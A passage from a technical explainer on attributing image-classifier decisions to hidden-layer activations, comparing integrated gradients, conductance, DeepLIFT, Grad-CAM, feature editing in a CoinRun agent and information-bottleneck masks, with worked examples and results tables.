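Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the actual values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defined it for the input of a network, but nothing in the calculation requires pixels. With zero as the baseline, the share of activation *k* in a hidden layer is

IGₖ = *a*ₖ · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*a*ₖ(*αa*) d*α*.

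The number *α* runs from 0 to 1, and *αa* is the block with every activation multiplied by *α*. The formula averages the gradient over all these scaled blocks and multiplies the average by the activation.

The shares add up to the change in the score between the baseline and the full block. To see why, consider how fast the score rises as we turn *α* up. By the chain rule, that speed is

d*F*(*αa*)/d*α* = Σₖ *a*ₖ · ∂*F*/∂*a*ₖ(*αa*).

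The right-hand side is what we get by adding up the insides of all the integrals. Therefore

Σₖ IGₖ = ∫₀¹ (d*F*(*αa*)/d*α*) d*α* = *F*(*a*) − *F*(0),

because adding up the speed over the whole journey gives the total distance covered. This property is called completeness. Zeros replacing negative sums put kinks in *F*, but a straight line crosses only a finite number of them, which doesn't affect the integral.

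The total is *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), not *F*(*a*), because later layers add constants and can produce a score even when all the block's activations are zero. In practice, the program approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, often ten to a few dozen, so completeness holds only approximately.

### Ear, fur and grass

A small example makes the differences between these methods easier to see. Suppose a layer has three channels, one value each, with activations of 2 for ear, 2 for fur and 3 for grass. The rest of the network computes

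score = min(ear + fur, 2),

which means that it adds the evidence for a dog and caps the total at 2. Here ear + fur is 4, so the score is 2.

| Question asked of the layer | Ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when this channel alone is removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest preserving mask, one solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
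| Smallest preserving mask, other solution | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gradient times activation is zero for all three channels because the total is so far above the cap that a slight change in ear or fur leaves the score at 2. These zeros correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't explain how the score got to 2.

Removing ear leaves fur with 2, which is enough to reach the cap, and removing fur leaves ear, which is also enough. Grass doesn't affect the score. Single-channel ablation therefore also gives zero for all three channels, even though ear and fur can replace each other and grass is irrelevant. Only removing channels jointly can distinguish these cases. Removing ear and fur together reduces the score to 0, while removing grass along with either one still leaves 2.

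For integrated gradients, we scale all three activations up together. At fraction *α*, ear + fur equals 4*α*, which reaches the cap at *α* = 0.5. The gradient for ear is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so it averages 0.5. Ear's share is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, and fur's is the same. The gradient for grass is always 0, so its share is 0. The shares add up to 2, the difference between the full score and the score of an empty layer. Ear's share of 1 means that ear and fur contributed equally to raising the score from 0 to 2, not that the score would fall by 1 without the ear.

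The smallest preserving mask keeps one channel, and ear and fur are equally good choices. Either mask shows that one piece of evidence was enough. It would be a mistake to conclude from the ear mask alone that fur played no part, or from the integrated gradients that the network needed both.

The four methods are all correct but measure different things. Gradient times activation measures the effect of a slight change, single removal the effect of taking out one feature, and integrated gradients the effect of a gradual build-up, while the mask search finds the smallest sufficient set. Their results would agree more closely if the score weren't capped. If the score were just ear + fur, the first three methods would all give 2, 2 and 0, and the smallest mask that preserved the full score would keep ear and fur.

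The example also shows a problem that can arise in a mask search. If the search starts with all multipliers at 1, all three gradients of the score are zero, so the first update comes only from the size penalty, which doesn't distinguish the ear feature from the grass feature.

### Two paths from nothing to the photograph

Integrated gradients can be applied to a hidden layer in two ways. The formula above scales the layer's activations up from zero. The alternative gradually brightens a black image into the photograph and tracks how the layer's activations change along the way. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced the second version as conductance, the share of the pixels' credit that flows through a particular unit.

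Their original formula added up contributions over all the pixels, which required special gradient operations and scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the sum over pixels cancels out through the chain rule. What remains is

conductanceₖ = ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*a*ₖ · (d*a*ₖ/d*α*) d*α*.

At each step, the program multiplies the gradient by the amount the activation has changed since the previous step. The sum of these products over all steps is the activation's share of the score. This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, but the path through the layer is usually curved because activations don't rise in proportion to the brightness of the photograph. The shares add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of the black image.

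The path can change how credit is divided. Suppose that, as the labrador brightens, the ear channel reaches 2 before the fur channel responds. The ear channel alone raises the score to the cap, so the fur channel's later rise has no effect. The shares are then 2, 0 and 0, which satisfy completeness, as 1, 1 and 0 do.

The straight line in activation space is simpler than the curved path and has an explicit baseline, but the blocks along it may be ones that no photograph could produce, while every block on the curved path comes from a real, if dim, image. Proofs that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties don't settle the choice between the two paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

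### How well the shares predict ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with measures that need less computation on a GoogLeNet with 5,484 filters, called channels here. For each measure, they took the ten highest-ranked channels in each of 100 photographs, removed them one at a time and correlated the fall in the class score with the measure. In another test, they used each measure to select a few channels that mattered for five classes and trained a simple classifier on only those channels. They averaged the accuracies over four sets of five classes, where guessing would score 20%.

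| Measure | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 channels | Accuracy with 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

A channel's activation is nearly useless for predicting the effect of removing it, since a channel can be highly active for grass, as in the example, without affecting the score. Gradient times activation best predicts the effect of removing a single channel, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the test favours it, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance did better at finding channels that identify a class, most clearly when the classifier could use only five channels.

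Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed channels from the network in order of conductance until its prediction changed. This took 3.7 channels on average, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. The channels were spread over the whole network, so the number isn't comparable to the 25 that Fong and colleagues had to preserve in one layer. The removals show that the highest-ranked channels affected the decision, which a correlation alone couldn't establish.

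Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of units in a small network for handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of activations that differed most from their black-image values to those values, and checked how closely the summed shares predicted the change in the output. Completeness guarantees a correct total only if all the activations are reset. For the 10% subset, integrated gradients was no better than the gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline, with average errors of 255.5 and 255.3 in the second convolutional layer.

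DeepLIFT did better, with an error of 145.7. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced this method, which compares every activation with its value for a reference input and passes the differences backwards through the network, so features can receive credit even where the gradient is zero. In the ear and fur example, the cap turns an input difference of 4 into an output difference of 2, so DeepLIFT's simpler rule passes back half of each activation and gives 1, 1 and 0. DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds, compared with 564 for integrated gradients with ten steps. However, it can divide credit differently in two networks that give the same output for every input, if their internal arithmetic differs. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it in every case. They also warn against relying on the gradient version, because its good result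 here may not carry over to networks that saturate.

### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

These comparisons used either a very small network or at most about a thousand photographs. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues calculated hidden-layer contributions for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and layers throughout ResNet-50. They used integrated gradients with ten steps to divide the top class's score, then added the shares over all positions to get one contribution per channel. This took about 0.3 seconds per photograph, roughly three times as long as a single-gradient version.

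Activations in this network are never negative, but a channel's contribution can be, which means that its activity lowered the class score. A list of strongly active channels therefore mixes those that raised the score, those that lowered it and those that had no effect.

Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Melander and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is nonzero. The index was higher for contributions at every depth, and it rose towards the output. Much of what a layer detects therefore seems to go unused in a given decision.

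In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This correlation was much weaker in later layers, where a channel was more likely to act mainly for or mainly against the class. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels respond to edges and textures that recur across the image, and that the network uses the negative contributions to cancel this repetition.

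They then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes. They found these modes without using class labels, by training a small second network to rebuild the contributions from a few modes at a time. They did the same with activations, and in the intermediate layers the contribution modes corresponded more closely to ImageNet classes than the activation modes did.

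To test whether these groups mattered, Melander and colleagues picked the modes most correlated with a class, then either removed their strongest channels or kept only those. For the spider class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. With only the selected channels kept, the network could recognise little besides black widows. Across classes, selecting channels by contribution worked better than selecting them by activation. The researchers selected the channels using the same validation set that supplied the test photographs, which may inflate the results of both methods but shouldn't favour contributions over activations.

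The contrast was stronger in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the deeper half of the network, removing the most prominent channels of the activation mode for a class harmed other classes more than it harmed that class. Some of these channels apparently carry information about the class while lowering its score.

Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, which is true in the sense that the calculation follows the network's own arithmetic from the layer to the score. But a channel's contribution need not equal the effect of removing it. The ear, for example, has a share of 1, yet ablating it has zero effect. Melander and colleagues' removal tests are better evidence of causal importance than the contributions alone.

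### Layer, baseline and size of the pieces

Each of these methods requires choosing a layer, and the attribution depends on that choice. Grad-CAM and its relatives usually use the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. In earlier layers, a share of the score may go to a much simpler feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues found an early channel for glare and a middle one for red regions, both with high conductance in photographs of different classes. In the ear and fur example, a unit one step later that computes min(ear + fur, 2) would receive the entire score, so the attribution would no longer distinguish ear from fur.

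Shares from different layers can't be added together, because each layer's channels already account for the whole change in the score. They account for all of it only if all the information passes through that layer. In the vision transformer, each processing step has a bypass that carries earlier results forward, so shares computed inside a step leave out whatever goes around it. Melander and colleagues found that removing one such step reduced performance by only about 10%.

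The baseline is the reference point against which the photograph's score is explained. With a baseline of zero, we explain how the score arose from an empty layer. If we use the average activations over many photographs, we explain why this photograph scores differently from an average one. Suppose the averages in our example are 0.5 for ear, 0.5 for fur and 1 for grass, which give a score of 1. Integrated gradients from this baseline assigns 0.5 to ear, 0.5 to fur and nothing to grass, because only one point of the score is left to explain. If the averages for ear and fur were both 1, the baseline score would already be 2 and every share would be zero.

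Replacing a channel's activations with their average isn't always less damaging than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeros did significantly less damage than averages in convolutional networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In language models, as described earlier, zeros tended to do more damage. One possible reason is that a convolutional detector often outputs zero but may rarely output its average, which is a weak signal. Other methods replace activations with random noise.

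A mask on inception4d can have one multiplier per channel (528), per position (196) or per unit (103,488). A unit mask has about twice as many multipliers as the photograph has pixels, so in principle it can separate the fur on the ear from the fur on the flank. It also has far more ways to reach the target score through a combination that the network would never use, which is the weakness that the deliberately irrelevant pruning exposed.

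Summing credit over a whole channel keeps the list of scores readable, but it can hide opposite effects. If a texture channel contributes +3 over the dog and −3 over the lawn, its total is zero, the same as a channel that had no effect. This is especially a risk in the early layers of ResNet-50, where the same channels tend to have large positive and negative contributions.

A channel mask also assumes that channels are a sensible way to divide the layer. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* tested this by rotating the activations into the same number of randomly mixed directions and removing one direction at a time. Removing a real channel had effects more concentrated on particular classes than removing a random mixture did, but the difference in overall accuracy was small.

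## Is attribution to activations more precise than a pixel mask?

An explanation of an image model's decision can be precise about which property of the image mattered, where that property was, or whether changing it would change the output. Channels are the network's own detectors, and attributing a decision to their activations identifies the property better than a pixel mask does, but usually shows its location less precisely. Precision about the effect of a change depends more on the design of the test than on whether researchers edit pixels or activations.

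### Which property mattered

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues doubt that a classification should be attributed to single pixels. A pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours, since the same dark pixel can belong to a labrador's eye, its nose or a shadow on the grass. Its value changes with brightness and contrast even when the dog stays the same, and a pixel is much lower-level than a concept such as "labrador retriever". They propose asking instead whether the feature detected at a position, such as a floppy ear, contributed to the classification.

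They argue this without testing it experimentally, and the argument is strongest against maps that score each pixel separately. A smooth mask selects whole regions, so it depends much less on what any single pixel means, but it still can't show which property of the region mattered.

In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. One of the network's outputs estimates the chance of completing the level, with a discount for time. The researchers used integrated gradients to divide this estimate among the activations of a hidden layer. In one frame the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for no obvious reason. The attribution showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. A pixel map might have highlighted the same shape, but it wouldn't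 have shown that the network treated it as a coin.

Attribution to activations only works if the features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers found meaningful features mainly in one of the network's five convolutional layers, and only after training on many different levels. Two of them rated features from networks trained on different numbers of levels, and on average judged 20% interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. They describe these figures as illustrative, because a rater could sometimes guess the number of levels and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. But the difference is large, and it suggests that the features a particular network happens to have learned limit how informative the attribution can be. Even an exact figure for a channel's share of the score wouldn't identify a property if the channel responds to several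 unrelated things.

### Where the property was

Activations record position less finely than pixels do. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, give typical grid sizes for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels: 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 in the deep layers, and 56 by 56 in a shallow one. (A CAM, or class activation map, is a weighted sum of a layer's channels, as in Grad-CAM.)

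A program has to enlarge such a grid before laying it over the photograph. On a 7 by 7 grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. If one cell has the value 1 and all the others 0, the usual method, bilinear interpolation, makes the value fade to zero over 32 pixels in each direction. This produces a blob 64 pixels wide that covers about 8% of the photograph, even if the evidence was an eye only ten pixels across. The blob's soft outline comes from the interpolation, not from the shape of the evidence. The blob may also be too narrow, because an activation's receptive field can be wider than the whole photograph.

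Deep layers also have their own noise. GoogLeNet shrinks its grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small window, which produces checkerboard patterns in the gradients. Olah and colleagues altered the gradient calculation to keep this noise from dominating their maps of positions. They shared the gradient among all the activations in a window in proportion to their size, then cancelled the remaining checkerboard.

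### The same methods at the same layer

Heatmaps from deep layers often look more accurate than gradient maps of the pixels, despite their coarse grid. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) examines how much of this difference comes from the method and how much from the layer. Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the final classification step. They usually apply integrated gradients to the pixels, where it has to explain the entire network, a much harder task.

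Rao and colleagues arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 square, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They then used each attribution method to explain the score for the class of one photograph. A method's localisation score was the share of its positive attribution that fell on the correct photograph, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. They applied every method to the pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, and produced 2,000 maps per method in each setting.

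When applied to pixels, the gradient methods put positive attribution outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. When applied to the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times activation localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM and most of its relatives to the pixels of VGG11, and the median score was below 0.25, worse than a uniform map. They conclude that the differences between some methods essentially vanish when they are applied to the same layer. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over integrated gradients in this test therefore came almost entirely from the layer.

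An extended version of the study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), found the same trend in seven networks, including GoogLeNet. The exception was Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which localised well at every depth, including on the pixels. But the variant that did best passes back only positive contributions, so its pixel map largely repeats the last layer's pattern and ignores evidence against the class in the layers between. It can also give a high score to pixels that have no influence on the output.

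Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients, which had a surprisingly large effect. They compared the smoothed maps' localisation scores with those of Grad-CAM on the last layer. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if both methods ranked the images in the same order from best to worst localised.

| Width of the blur in pixels | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
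|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 33 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 129 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 257 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

With the widest blur, integrated gradients on the pixels of VGG11 even localised better than Grad-CAM on the last layer. Deep maps therefore seem to look accurate partly because they average over a neighbourhood, which a researcher can also do to a pixel map afterwards. The test favours blur, though, because attribution only has to fall in the correct quarter of the image, however spread out it is within that quarter.

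Blurring doesn't always help. It improved gradient times input (the pixel version of gradient times activation) on VGG11, but barely on ResNet18. It also failed on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the values passing between layers. Rao and colleagues suspect that this recentring scrambles which contributions count as positive.

### Credit for places the network can't use

The four-photograph test may penalize a correct map. The network processes the whole square at once, so if two photographs show similar dogs, the second dog may raise the score for the first one's class, and a map that marks both could be correct.

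Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by running each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own classifier, so that no photograph could affect another's score. They put photographs of the same class in opposite corners and sought an explanation for only one photograph's score. The gradient methods were almost perfect at every layer, since the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Grad-CAM wrongly marked both photographs.

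The mistake occurs because Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies every activation in the channel by that average. Suppose there are four photographs with one position each, and a dog channel has activations of 3 over both dogs and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is 4 at the connected dog and 0 at the other three positions, so the average is 1 and Grad-CAM assigns 3 to each dog. Multiplying gradient and activation separately at each position instead gives 12 to the connected dog and 0 to the other, which shows that the layer contained the right location and the averaging removed it.

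Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found a similar failure in single images. They trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most CAM methods still assigned positive scores there. The same kind of averaging may be responsible. These results are evidence against using a channel's activation map to show where the channel mattered, as Fong and colleagues also did when displaying their channel masks.

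A method can avoid marking impossible places and still mark the wrong part of the correct photograph, so a finer test needs images in which the right pixels are known. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six kinds of shape were the classes, and all had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background could not help distinguish them. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images. It is therefore reasonable to treat the shape's pixels as the correct answer.

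Domeniconi and colleagues used these images mainly to check measures for grading heatmaps. Average Drop, a popular one, multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and records how much the network's confidence falls. Of the measures they compared, it matched the known answers least well. On ImageNet photographs, a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real methods, presumably because a photograph at half brightness is still easy to recognise. Claims that one kind of map is more precise therefore deserve caution if they rely on Average Drop.

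They also proposed ARCC, a measure of map quality, and RefineCAM, a method for sharpening coarse maps. A map scores higher on ARCC if it ranks pixels by their effect on the output, is small, and stays similar when recomputed on the masked image. RefineCAM enlarges the maps from several layers and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. The table shows ARCC scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for the best map of each kind.

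| Kind of map | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shallow layer | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| RefineCAM | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Pixels or image regions directly | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Maps built from activations scored best on three of the four networks, and DeepLIFT applied to pixels scored best on VGG11. The scores varied a lot between photographs, and RefineCAM made four of the five CAM methods worse on Swin-Tiny, a kind of vision transformer. Multiplying maps also tends to make them smaller, which raises the ARCC score whether or not the remaining pixels are the right ones. The comparison shows that activations from several layers can produce a competitive map, but it didn't include optimised pixel masks, so it doesn't show that activations locate evidence better than a pixel mask does.

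Even perfect agreement with the shape's pixels wouldn't show which property the network used, because a shape's colour and outline occupy the same region. Clark and colleagues found a similar limit with their watermark.

### Does changing it change the output?

A good attribution should predict what happens when someone changes what it identifies. The CoinRun researchers tested this by editing their network so it could no longer use a particular feature.

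They first collected attributions for a few thousand game frames and reduced them to a few recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates many lists of numbers as sums of a few nonnegative lists. Each pattern was close to a single channel. In one frame chosen as an illustration, ten pairs of position and pattern carried more than 80% of the total attribution, counting both positive and negative shares. They consider such concentration unusual for networks trained on ImageNet. It makes the explanation easy to read but doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct.

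For the edit, write a pattern as a list *v* with one number per channel, and the activations at one position as a list *a*. The part of *a* that lies along *v* is

(*a* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*,

and the edit subtracts it before the next layer can use it. If *v* is (0, 1, 0) and *a* is (2, 5, 1), what remains is (2, 0, 1). In practice, the researchers built the subtraction into the next layer's weights, so it applied at every position in every frame. They removed a pattern for buzzsaws in one copy of the network and a pattern for enemies moving left in another. Each version then played 10,000 levels.

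| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised failures at buzzsaws from 37 levels to 1,276, while other kinds of failure stayed about the same or fell slightly. General damage to the network should have raised those failures too. Removing a different feature from the same layer serves as a control, and it left buzzsaw failures at 0.36%. These results are strong evidence that the network used the feature to avoid buzzsaws.

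The enemy edit was less precise, because failures at enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. The paper points out that enemies can turn around, so the network may have failed to notice an enemy moving left that then hit the player while moving right.

The last row of the table shows that the buzzsaw feature didn't carry all of the network's information about buzzsaws. Removing the feature produced 39% of the increase in buzzsaw failures that making buzzsaws invisible did. The two increases should have been about equal if the network could detect buzzsaws only through this feature. Failures need not rise in proportion to the information lost, so this doesn't mean that 39% of the information passed through the feature. But the edited network clearly still detected many buzzsaws. It has no connections that skip a layer, so the remaining information must have passed through other combinations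 of channels in the same layer. The researchers repeated the edit but couldn't get beyond about 50% on this measure without harming the network's other abilities.

Making the buzzsaws invisible is a pixel edit, and it had by far the larger effect. It is the better test of whether buzzsaws matter to the network, because it removes the evidence before the network can process it. Editing activations answers a narrower question that a pixel edit can't, which is how much the network relies on one particular internal feature.

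### Signs that look wrong

In CoinRun, a positive attribution should mean that an object is good for the player, and a negative one that it is bad. Attributions usually fit this, with coins positive and enemies negative. But in one frame the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

The researchers' best guess is that credit can be split in odd ways between features that tend to appear together. Suppose the end of a level always contains both a coin and a long wall, and seeing it should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points. One network might add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, while another might add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate whenever the two appear together, so training does little to favor one over the other. The wall's negative share correctly describes the second network's arithmetic,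 but it doesn't mean that walls are dangerous in the game.

Attributions were even stranger in unusual frames. In one, the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw, and its estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Most features in that frame had both large positive and large negative attributions. The recurring patterns also often miss a significant part of the attribution in such frames, which is unfortunate because people want explanations for rare mistakes. Editing a feature gives safer evidence than the sign of its attribution, but as the ear and fur example showed, removing one feature may change nothing if another can replace it.

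### Masks that find another route

Removing one feature chosen in advance is unlikely to give a misleading result by chance, but a search over many multipliers can find combinations that the network never uses. Every pruning method tested in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* did this, selecting some neurons that had been inactive for the image and became active only after the pruning.

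This can happen because a neuron outputs zero whenever its negative inputs outweigh its positive ones. If a mask removes the neurons that supply the negative inputs, the inactive neuron can become active and may help restore the score. A mask on a single layer can't activate an inactive channel in that layer, because any multiple of zero is zero, but it can still activate neurons in later layers.

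Searches over pixels have the same problem. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched for masks that score as high as possible on the insertion test, which reveals a photograph's pixels from most to least important and averages the class probability over the steps. Without further constraints, their search got the best insertion scores of any method they tried, but it also made VGG16 return a requested class from a completely black image in 94.7% of attempts. Since a black image contains no evidence, the search must have created the evidence.

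They then checked which channels these masks relied on. For each original photograph, they removed channels from a late layer one by one, each time choosing the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels set to zero. If a mask relies on the same channels as the original photograph, its score should fall sharply.

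| Kind of pixel map | Insertion score, VGG16 | Share surviving, VGG16 | Insertion score, ResNet50 | Share surviving, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained search | 0.729 | 79% | 0.849 | 82% |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 37% | 0.516 | 41% |
| Search held close to the original activations | 0.512 | 36% | 0.590 | 42% |

The unconstrained masks kept most of their score, so they had largely produced the same output in a different way. The extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues did much better, which suggests that their area limit and smoothness offer some protection. The unconstrained masks changed the output more effectively than any others but were the worst guide to the original decision, so a high score on an output test can't establish that a mask is precise.

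The method in the last row of the table uses activations to improve a pixel mask. At each step of the search, Zhang and McMillan discard any part of the gradient that would push an activation further from its value in the original photograph. With this restriction, the search produced the requested class from a black image in only 0.1% of attempts on VGG16, and its insertion scores were still higher than those of extremal perturbations. It took 1.58 seconds per map instead of 33.5. The explanation is still a map of pixels, though, so it doesn't show which property mattered.

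### When the edited activations are unnatural

Setting channels to zero can put a layer into a state it never reaches with real images, which Zhang and McMillan acknowledge as a limit of their check. Activation-Deactivation switches activations off inside the network to avoid filling in hidden pixels, which can cause the same problem. Zhang and McMillan tried replacing the channels with their averages, but this didn't solve the problem because averages can add signals of their own and sometimes raised the score.

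The concern extends to more careful edits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from the values a network naturally produces. Such an edit can switch on a normally dormant circuit and appear to confirm a false hypothesis. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing part of a layer's activations can work through a dormant parallel pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The 2026 paper provides test cases where it is known whether an intervention misleads, so researchers can check methods for detecting the problem.

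Locating information in a model also may not show where to intervene to change its behaviour. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that, in language models, the layer where a tracing method located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit.

As a control, Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of channels at random, and about 99.5% of the insertion score remained for every method. Setting that many channels to zero therefore did little harm in itself, and the large drops for the other maps came from losing those particular channels. Removing important channels together may still create a stranger state than removing random ones, since the random channels may have been nearly inactive to begin with.

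## Can denoising the activations help?

Ablation can put a layer into an unnatural state, and gradient maps are often covered in specks that readers can't interpret. Denoising is a natural thing to try for both problems, but "activation denoising" can refer to at least five operations, which treat different things as noise.

| Operation | What counts as noise | What it changes | What the result shows |
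|---|---|---|---|
| Replace activations with noise | Information the prediction doesn't need | The activations of one layer | Which information is enough for the prediction |
| Block weak units in the backward pass | Units with small or negative shares of the score | The gradient, not the activations | Which pixels affect the score through the strongest units |
| Average over random changes | Differences between the maps of nearly identical images or networks | The image or the weights, many times over | The average sensitivity near the image or network |
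| Restore clean activations | Damage to the input image | Selected activations in a run on the damaged image | Whether those activations bring the output back |
| Apply a learned denoiser | Combinations that the network rarely produces | Activations that someone has edited | How the network responds to a more natural edit |

Any of these denoising methods may make an explanation more accurate or only smoother, and may hide a weak feature that the network uses. Replacing activations with noise and restoring clean ones give more direct evidence, because both test how the output changes.

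### Adding noise to find what is needed

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replace as much of a layer as they can with noise while keeping the prediction. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, mixes each activation *a* with random noise *ε*:

*z* = *λa* + (1 − *λ*)*ε*.

This is an activation mask with one multiplier *λ* per unit and a random baseline. The noise matches the activation's usual mean and variance across photographs, so each replacement value is plausible on its own. However, a whole layer of independent random values may still be unnatural.

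The method then estimates how many bits of information about *a* survive the mixing. It compares the spread of values that *z* can take for this photograph with the spread expected from noise alone. If the noise has mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate is

bits = log₂(1 / (1 − *λ*)) + ((1 − *λ*)² + *λ*²*a*² − 1) / (2 ln 2).

If *λ* is 0.5, an activation of 3 gives 1 + 1.5/1.386, or about 2.08 bits. An activation of 0 gives 1 − 0.75/1.386, or about 0.46 bits. The activation of 3 passes more information because it shifts *z* well away from the values that noise usually produces. The activation of 0 still passes some, because *z* stays closer to zero than pure noise would.

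These bits don't measure relevance on their own, since a strong grass activation passes as much information as an equally strong ear activation. Relevance comes from the search for *λ*, which minimises

classification loss + *β* · information.

The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen class, and *β* sets how heavily information is penalized. The search starts with every *λ* at about 0.993, so almost nothing changes at first, and then takes ten steps. Each step uses ten copies of the photograph with different noise. A unit keeps a high *λ* only if its information lowers the classification loss by more than the penalty it adds.

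Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask during the search, because otherwise it develops a grid pattern where the network skips positions. To display the result, they sum the bits across all channels at each position, so the map no longer separates ear shape from fur. Summing across positions instead would give bits per channel, but it would count information shared by several channels in full for each one.

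### Not needed is not the same as not used

The estimate can be too high but never too low, so a region with zero bits isn't necessary for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network might still use that region when no noise is present. They also say that the search may discard some of the evidence if a photograph shows several objects of the same class. For example, one of two labradors could get zero bits even though both raise the score.

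The penalty on information also works against weak features. Schulz and colleagues got their best results with *β* at about 10 divided by the number of units in the layer, which would be roughly 0.0001 for the 103,488 units of inception4d. An activation that passes 2.08 bits, or 1.44 in the natural-logarithm units of the loss, would then add about 0.00014 to the loss. If the class already has a probability of 99.9%, raising it to 100% would reduce the loss by only 0.001, enough to offset the penalty for just seven such activations. Noise would therefore replace a feature that contributes slightly through dozens of units.

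Schulz and colleagues tested the maps on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box around the object covered less than a third of the image. For a box of *n* pixels, they measured the share of the *n* highest-scored pixels that fell inside it.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Best of the ten earlier methods | 0.468 | 0.441 |
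| Information bottleneck | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The improvement is large, but as in the pointing game, a method can score well on this test by finding the object, whether or not the network used it. A second test removed image tiles from most to least important and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two accuracy curves. The bottleneck scored best in three of four settings, sometimes narrowly (0.573 against 0.565 in one). These small leads are weak evidence, since Schulz and colleagues had tuned their method on the same measure.

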